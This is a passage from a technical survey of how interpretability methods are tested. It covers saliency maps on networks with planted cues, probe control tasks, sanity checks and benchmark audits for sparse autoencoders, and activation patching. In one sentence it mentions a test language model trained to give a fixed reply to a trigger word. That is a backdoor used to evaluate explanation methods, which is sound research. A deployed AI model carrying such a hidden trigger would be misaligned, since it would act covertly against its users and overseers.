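Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. Each network's photos contained one of five cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. None of the five methods tested on these networks (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently scored near 1. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. SHAP's scores for watermarks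 also rose with the size of the lettering, so it worked best on the watermarks people would be most likely to notice without it.

A similar test of attention used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was changed to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is stronger evidence than either side had in the earlier dispute over attention, because the right answer is known. However, the test covers only one kind of recurrent network.

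### Rules that involve several objects

Real networks may base a prediction on several features rather than a single watermark. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SMERF, a benchmark for testing attribution methods in such cases. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these can be missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. Seven rules determine the labels. Two depend on one object, such as "positive if the large box is present". The other five involve more than one, such as "if the large box is present, check for the small box; otherwise, read the letter".

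To confirm that a network had learned its rule, the researchers tested it on new images of every kind. Near-perfect accuracy on images that differ in only one object shows which objects affect the network's output.

A map succeeded if more than half of its total attribution fell on the relevant objects. For the one-object rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and a relative of Guided Backprop did not. The plain gradient had passed the weights test in 2018, so a method can pass a sanity check and still fail to pick out the relevant objects.

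Results were worse for the other five rules. Only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every kind of image that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only for the rule that both boxes must be present. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

### Inputs that help only by cancelling noise

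So far the correct answer has been clear. It is less clear when an input is unrelated to the label but still improves the prediction. Suppose a network has two inputs,

$$a = s + n, \qquad b = n,$$

where $s$ is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and $n$ is noise unrelated to the disease. The best model computes $a - b = s$ and is always right. By itself, $b$ predicts the disease no better than a coin toss. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of $a$ alone is right 63% of the time. So $b$ is a suppressor variable: it helps only by cancelling the noise in $a$. In a photo, part of the background can play this role by showing how bright the lighting was.

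For a sick patient with $n = 3$, the inputs are $a = 4$ and $b = 3$. The slopes are 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives scores of 4 and −3. With more noise, the score for $b$ can grow in magnitude without limit.

This score is correct as a description of the model. Replacing $b$ with 0 moves the output from 1 to 4, so a map that gave $b$ no importance would be unfaithful. The score would be wrong only if someone read it as a claim about the data, for example that $b$ is a sign of the disease. The hospital may also need to know that the model uses $b$, because the model's accuracy would fall to 63% at a second hospital whose equipment always recorded $b$ as 0.

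In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) treat importance given to suppressors as an error, because they think users often expect an explanation to find features related to the outcome. Their benchmark has 40,000 images for each task, showing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the linear task, each class has its own shape in a fixed place. There are also three non-linear tasks. In one, the shapes multiply the background instead of adding to it. In another, they move and rotate. In the third, the XOR task, both shapes appear together, and the class depends on whether they have the same brightness.

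The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or ordinary photos. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel beside a shape carries some of the noise that covers the shape. The network can use that pixel to subtract the noise from the shape, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of network and compared them with two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself. No method was best overall, and many often failed to beat these baselines significantly. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all 16 methods on the moving shapes and in the XOR task. Networks with similar accuracy produced very different maps. Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most cases, but the methods did not necessarily become less faithful, because a map could lose points for marking a background pixel that the network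 had subtracted. The results with independent noise are better evidence about faithfulness because that background has no suppressors.

The XOR task also shows that importance is hard to define by a link to the label. Each shape is bright half the time in both classes, so no single pixel in it predicts the class, just as $b$ alone doesn't predict the disease. Clark and colleagues count these pixels as important because they used the shapes to define the classes. With real data, nobody knows what defines the classes, and checking one pixel at a time wouldn't distinguish a shape from a suppressor. Later work, including *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), uses the same benchmark, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to study how to reduce attributions to suppressors.

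### Networks built by hand

A tester can choose a network's weights directly instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests that each check one function. They worked out the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually 0. The table gives each method's mean squared error, where 0 is perfect. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP are two ways of estimating SHAP's scores.

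| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| A value of zero is informative | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 |

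Gradient times input fails when a feature value of zero is informative, because multiplying any slope by zero gives a score of zero. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same values, so the gap between them is probably estimation error. Like the results of removal tests, these results depend on the reference value, and another choice could change which scores count as correct.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. In one network, some inputs add the same constant to the raw score of every class. The final step, which turns raw scores into probabilities, cancels the constant, so these inputs should get no attribution. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this network. Explaining the raw scores instead, with the normalisation that DeepLIFT's designers recommend, reduced the error to 0. A tester who ran only the default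 version might have blamed the DeepLIFT method rather than Captum's implementation of it.

### Known and unsuspected cues

In all these tests, the tester knows where to look, but in practice people want explanations to reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of. Two studies by Adebayo and others examined whether explanations do this.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in their training photos against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network was right on 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. They used the similarity measure SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with a mask covering the whole background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad scored 0.075. Against a second mask, weighted by the attribution for the background alone, VarGrad scored 0.98, the highest of any method. The second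 mask is partly circular because it builds an attribution map into the correct answer.

The first mask also has a problem, because the background was enough for an accurate answer but nobody had shown that the network relied on it alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also classify the animals without their backgrounds. This is why they randomise the labels first. They make a related objection to an earlier benchmark, Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*.

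Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photos, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, it was 2 with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. People rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

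Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied unsuspected cues. For example, they trained a network to sort children's hand X-rays into five age groups, after adding a hospital tag to every X-ray in the pre-puberty group. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups, and counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% moved to the pre-puberty group. They counted a network as sound only if fewer than 10% moved, for every cue and class.

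The table shows average SSIM values for this task.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected network's maps of tagged X-rays, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's maps of tagged X-rays, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Affected and sound networks' maps of untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

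The first row shows that a tester who suspects the tag can find it on the map. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. Guided Backprop has the highest value in both rows, as expected of a method that behaves like an edge detector.

The third row represents a tester who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this tester could not rely on the maps to reveal the network's use of the tag. Values below 0.4 mean that the two networks' maps differed, but maps from two sound networks trained separately might differ as much, and most testers have only one network to look at. A blurred background was even harder to detect than the tag, and all the methods struggled to reveal it even to a tester who knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however,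 argues that some explanations may be able to detect unsuspected cues.

The 2022 paper also included a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only one group was told that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, again from 1 to 5. One explanation method was TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names. Another listed influential training images. These are the median ratings:

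| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Affected model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Affected model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and were using TCAV rejected the affected model. TCAV requires the user to name a concept, so it makes sense that a warning would help. Without a warning, ratings with SmoothGrad and TCAV fell from 4 to 3, while ratings without an explanation stayed at 4. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 is not low enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

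### Regions marked by doctors

Medical researchers often compare saliency maps with regions that doctors have marked. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common conditions. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Its maps matched the marked regions better when the model was more confident.

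These results matter to a doctor using a map to locate disease, but they don't measure faithfulness, because the radiologists didn't mark what the network used. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar give the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat from the player and the glove. A map that correctly showed what this network used would leave out the bat, so it would score zero when compared with the bat's location.

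The link with confidence is ambiguous for the same reason. The network might rely on the diseased area more often when its confidence is high, or Grad-CAM might be more accurate in those cases. In a planted test, the tester has established what the network uses, so a bad score is evidence against the method.

### Do small planted cases carry over to large networks?

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar argue that a method's results on SMERF are roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well it will do on harder, real tasks. To support this, they replaced the black backgrounds with photos of baseball stadiums, and scores fell. Even with one-object rules, every method scored far below the threshold on the kinds of image where it did worst. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly defends synthetic tests as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

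But a hand-built network can be harder to explain than a trained one. On the logical OR in *XAI-Units*, the error of gradient times input was 3.287 for the hand-built network and 0.066 for a trained one. Where one feature cancelled another, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for a trained one. Lee, Wong and colleagues suspect that their hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few neurons whose slope becomes zero, while training spreads it across many. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs could be too strict and lead people to reject a method that would have worked for what they needed.

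Planted cues may also differ from natural ones. A planted watermark has a clear outline, while a real shortcut might be a slight difference in contrast across the whole X-ray. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from tests with planted faults might not transfer to real-world use. It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger models. Most of the networks tested are small by current standards, although *XAI-Units* includes a language model with about a billion parameters, trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger word.

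Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, developers train others that are guaranteed to use known features and check that the method highlights those features. For its Grad-CAM test, the hospital would use its own X-rays and the same network design. It could plant a token in the X-rays used to train one network and a faint change in contrast in those used to train another. It could also include a network that ignores both, to measure false alarms. The people reading the maps should not know which network is which.

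## Testing probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe might predict a patient's sex from layer 12 of the pneumonia network with high accuracy, but a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels from almost any activations. The tester has to separate what the activations contain from what the probe learned from its labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem because they are trained networks too, and an SAE will return a list of features for any activations, including those of a random network.

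### Training the same probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on labels that have nothing to do with language. They probed ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on the sentence around it. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help here. The probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. (If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing would carry over to new sentences and every probe would fail.)

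The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe scores 97.3% on the real task, 0.1 points higher, but it also learns 92.8% of the arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Drastically shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help.

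Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and accuracy on the second layer was only slightly higher than on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors (96.3%). But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information ELMo computed from the sentence.

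This argument only works if the activations affect how easy the control task is, and that makes selectivity hard to interpret as a property of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The probe therefore looked like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's tag.

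*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. A probe that has to memorise a long list therefore scores badly even without a control task. The paper also reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

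Random labels are still useful if the tester shuffles them in a way that preserves the shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. For the pneumonia network, the equivalent shortcut is the hospital. A tester could shuffle the patients' sex labels within each hospital, so that the control probe can exploit only differences between hospitals in the proportion of women.

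### Information the network doesn't need

Even a selective probe shows only that the network encodes a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made this point by training networks for which the property was useless. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One set was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the three answers.

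A probe then read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing gives 50%. The software that sorted the sentences agreed with earlier tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. These few sentences are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 50% and 82.8%.

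Most of the information seems to have come from the word vectors, which the networks took from an earlier model. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of this design with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on a fine-tuned network can therefore detect information that came from an earlier stage of training. This is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a null model that keeps the word vectors and randomises the later layers.

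To find out whether a network uses a property, a tester has to remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes. This is called amnesic probing. Kim and colleagues did a simple version of it when they subtracted the linear trace of sex from the chest X-ray networks.

### What an SAE claims

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activations $x$ and decides how active each feature is, with most features at zero. The decoder stores a direction $d_j$ for each feature and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

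$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $z_j$ is how active feature $j$ is and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping few features active. The usual measure of closeness is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation.

For feature 500 to be the network's feature for "pacemaker", the encoder has to activate it on X-rays with pacemakers, and the decoder's direction has to be the one the network uses for pacemakers. An SAE can get one right and the other wrong, and many tests check only one.

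*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features were consistently easier to describe in words than those of the comparison methods, especially in a model's early layers. But such a comparison doesn't show that the features came from anything the model had learned.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They took 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored how well the descriptions predicted which words activated each feature. On the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near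 chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed even the word's identity from the SAE's input.

The features from random networks really are easy to describe. One responded to the word "tasks", another to "small", and another to "Pul", as in "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer". A random layer can preserve this kind of pattern. If the activations are $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

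$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries are active, and an SAE can look for them in the new activations. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random layers can make the activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

They then looked for a measure that would tell the networks apart, and tried the entropy of the words that activate a feature:

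$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is word $w$'s share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, since the features in the noise control had it too, and nobody could describe them. But only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions.

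So the test shows that the average description score is not reliable evidence of learning, but Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. The scores separated trained from random networks better in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

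### Planting 3,200 features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using artificial activations made from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and set them to use about 20 at a time. They counted an original feature as found if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

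They tested four designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number for every input. BatchTopK keeps that number on average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka learns nested sets of features, from small to large.

In one version of the test, all the planted features were equally common. TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance; BatchTopK, for example, found three features out of 3,200.

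The other version was more realistic. The most common features appeared in about 6% of the activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the planted features and the other three found only 7–9% (about 220 to 290 features). Nearly all of these were among the most common. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions add up to roughly the same activation, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions. Missing a feature that appears three times in a million activations also adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to correct the omission.

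Real activations may not resemble the ones in this test, because the planted features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose planted features are correlated. Most designs again matched the planted features poorly despite explaining most of the variance. Across the eight results, however, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by how well they matched the planted features, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. Explained variance may therefore help in choosing between SAEs, even though a high value doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right features.

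TopK's success didn't carry over to real language models, where it had no clear advantage in the next test.

### Freezing half of the SAE

For real activations, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one half stays random:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
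- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that decide which inputs activate each feature. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If a score measures whether the SAE has learned meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should easily beat all three. The paper reports that the frozen versions scored about as well as ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, French text from other text, and measures how accurately that feature does so. Causal editing replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still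 says that people there speak French.

Each of these headline figures comes from the frozen version that did best on that score. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with about 160 features active at a time.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
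| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen SAE does well on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs each, ordinary SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Many of the gaps are small, but it is too strong to say that frozen SAEs "match" ordinary ones.

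A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder is a poor null model for sparse probing and interpretability scores, because both depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that every feature had another feature's direction. Sparse probing hardly changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and interpretability stayed at 0.790, but causal editing fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

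The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison for sparse probing. It scored 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5, so it achieved about 60% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. This is high for random features, partly because the SAE has 73,728 of them and the test picks the best one for each concept, so some will fit by luck. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

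The frozen decoder is the relevant version for causal editing, and it scored 0.554 against 0.720. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, so the frozen decoder did little better than no edit. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The ordinary SAE scored 0.527, and a close result is uninformative when the whole range is that narrow.

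### Does the soft-frozen decoder still learn?

Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the ordinary SAE on causal editing, so the case against the causal-editing score depends heavily on whether that decoder's directions are really random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in $10^{315}$ that a given true feature falls within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must be doing well by combining nearly random directions.

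However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 permits a turn of about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the decoder can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u.$$

This new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. So training can bring every direction in the soft-frozen decoder much closer to a feature than a random direction would be, even though it can't align the two exactly.

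Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which let us check this explanation. The last column shows the highest similarity a direction can reach with a feature at right angles to its starting point.

| Required similarity to the random start | Causal editing | Possible similarity to a new feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.728 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.681 | 0.31 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.562 | 0 |

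The directions in the last row were drawn in the same way as in the other rows. Those of the frozen decoder in the previous table were drawn to match the spread of real activations, so that decoder also reflected some information about the model. Most of the drop comes when the directions go from slightly adjustable to completely fixed, as one would expect if a small learned shift is enough for editing. This doesn't prove that the shift is towards meaningful features, but it does make the soft-frozen decoder a weak example of a random SAE.

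Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions on the same data, compare them on the same scores with several random seeds, and report the gap for each score separately. This requires only modest compute, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. A tester should give most weight to the version that freezes the half that the score depends on.

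### An audit of the scores

Developers of new SAE designs usually compare them on SAEBench, a collection of scores that includes sparse probing, interpretability and causal editing. Chanin checked six of its scores against five requirements:

1. Where the true features are known, a better SAE should get a higher score.
2. The score should rise as an SAE trains.
3. Evaluating the same SAE again with another random seed should give nearly the same score.
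4. Differences between SAEs should be clearly larger than the ups and downs within one training run.
5. Settings that are supposed to be interchangeable should rank the SAEs in the same order.

Two scores did especially badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several professions, switches off the $N$ features that matter most to one of the probes, and checks that this probe loses more accuracy than the others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that mixes up two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the $N$ features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears.

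With $N = 500$, both scores fell as training went on, so an SAE that had barely started training would score higher than a finished one. With the standard setting of $N = 10$, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs in one experiment. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data with planted features, and it got a lower SCR score with $N = 10$ than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With $N = 500$, SAEs that matched the planted features better tended to get lower SCR scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). Chanin recommends using neither score.

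Sparse probing tracked the planted features much better, with a rank correlation of 0.82 in a version using 16 features per concept. But on simple concepts, nearly every sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored above 0.99, so the test couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. The most reliable score came from a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

For the third requirement, Chanin evaluated one SAE five times and took the standard deviation $s$ of each score. If two SAEs get one evaluation each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five evaluations give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96:

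$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For TPP with $N = 500$, $s$ is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.039. If one SAE scores 0.345 and another 0.375, the 0.030 difference could easily be noise. For sparse probing with one feature, the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. The headline gap of 0.03 between frozen and ordinary SAEs would be too small to detect with one evaluation of each, so a tie on this score may only mean the test is too noisy.

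The threshold covers only the noise from evaluating an SAE, since all five evaluations used the same one. A developer can't use it to determine whether a new design is better, because training the same design again produces a different SAE. To examine this, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each. Only seven of the 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

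The audit also found evidence in favor of SAEs, since training clearly improved most of their scores. Chanin scored an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, setting its threshold so that it had as many active features as a trained one. It got 0.744 on sparse probing against 0.858 for the trained SAE, 0.694 against 0.790 on interpretability, and 0.291 against 0.697 on causal editing. Its TPP and SCR scores were lower too, though the TPP gap was small compared with the noise. But 0.744 is a high score for random weights, and someone who compared it only with guessing could mistake this SAE for a weak but working one.

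### SAEs against simpler supervised methods

Beating a random SAE doesn't make an SAE the best tool for a task. If a tester has labelled examples of a concept, an obvious comparison method is logistic regression on the raw activations. Another is the difference in means,

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}},$$

which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The result is a direction that a tester can use to detect the concept or to steer the model towards it, with no SAE to train.

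According to Chanin's summary, SAEs have tended to do worse in such comparisons. Kantamneni and others found in 2025 that probes built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when labels were scarce or wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. A short list of meaningful features should have helped in those conditions. Wu and others, who built the steering benchmark AxBench, found that SAEs were worse at steering models than the difference in means or a simple written instruction. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results on a safety-related probing task.

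The best defence of SAEs is that these comparisons give the supervised methods labels, which SAEs don't need. Logistic regression can find the metal token only if somebody has already thought of it and labelled X-rays by whether they contain it. An SAE produces a list of candidate features without any labels, and its main attraction for auditors is that the list might include something nobody suspected. How well an SAE detects known concepts doesn't show whether it can find unsuspected ones.

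An SAE's list of features has to be reasonably stable to be useful for checking what a network uses. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different random seed. So if one SAE has no "metal token" feature, that is little evidence that the network ignores the token.

A hospital that already suspects the token should label some X-rays and use logistic regression, then cover the token to see whether the pneumonia score changes. If it has no specific suspicion, it could train several SAEs with different seeds and look first at the features that recur. It should discard any that also appear in a copy of the network with random weights. The remaining features are only candidates, and the hospital would still have to edit the X-rays to find out which ones affect the diagnosis.

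## Testing claims about circuits and causes inside a network

Researchers test claims about circuits by changing a network's activations, as in amnesic probing, and observing the output. These experiments provide better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but a change in the output is sometimes misleading.

### Copying activations between runs

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which components supply the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs:

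1. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.

A common measure is the logit difference $L$, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". If $L$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is

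$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75.$$

Restoring this one component recovers three quarters of the difference. Ablation instead replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no relevant information, such as zero or an average over many prompts. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the network still shows the behaviour.

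A component may correlate with the output because it tracks something that later layers ignore. Patching replaces only that component in the corrupted run, so it must have caused any change in the output. The result can depend on the direction of the patch, so it is worth patching in both directions. If the answer needs both components A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect, while corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, while corrupting A alone has no effect.

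### A patch that switches on a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within a component's activations, because they expect a concept to occupy a direction and not a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Their smallest example has an input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

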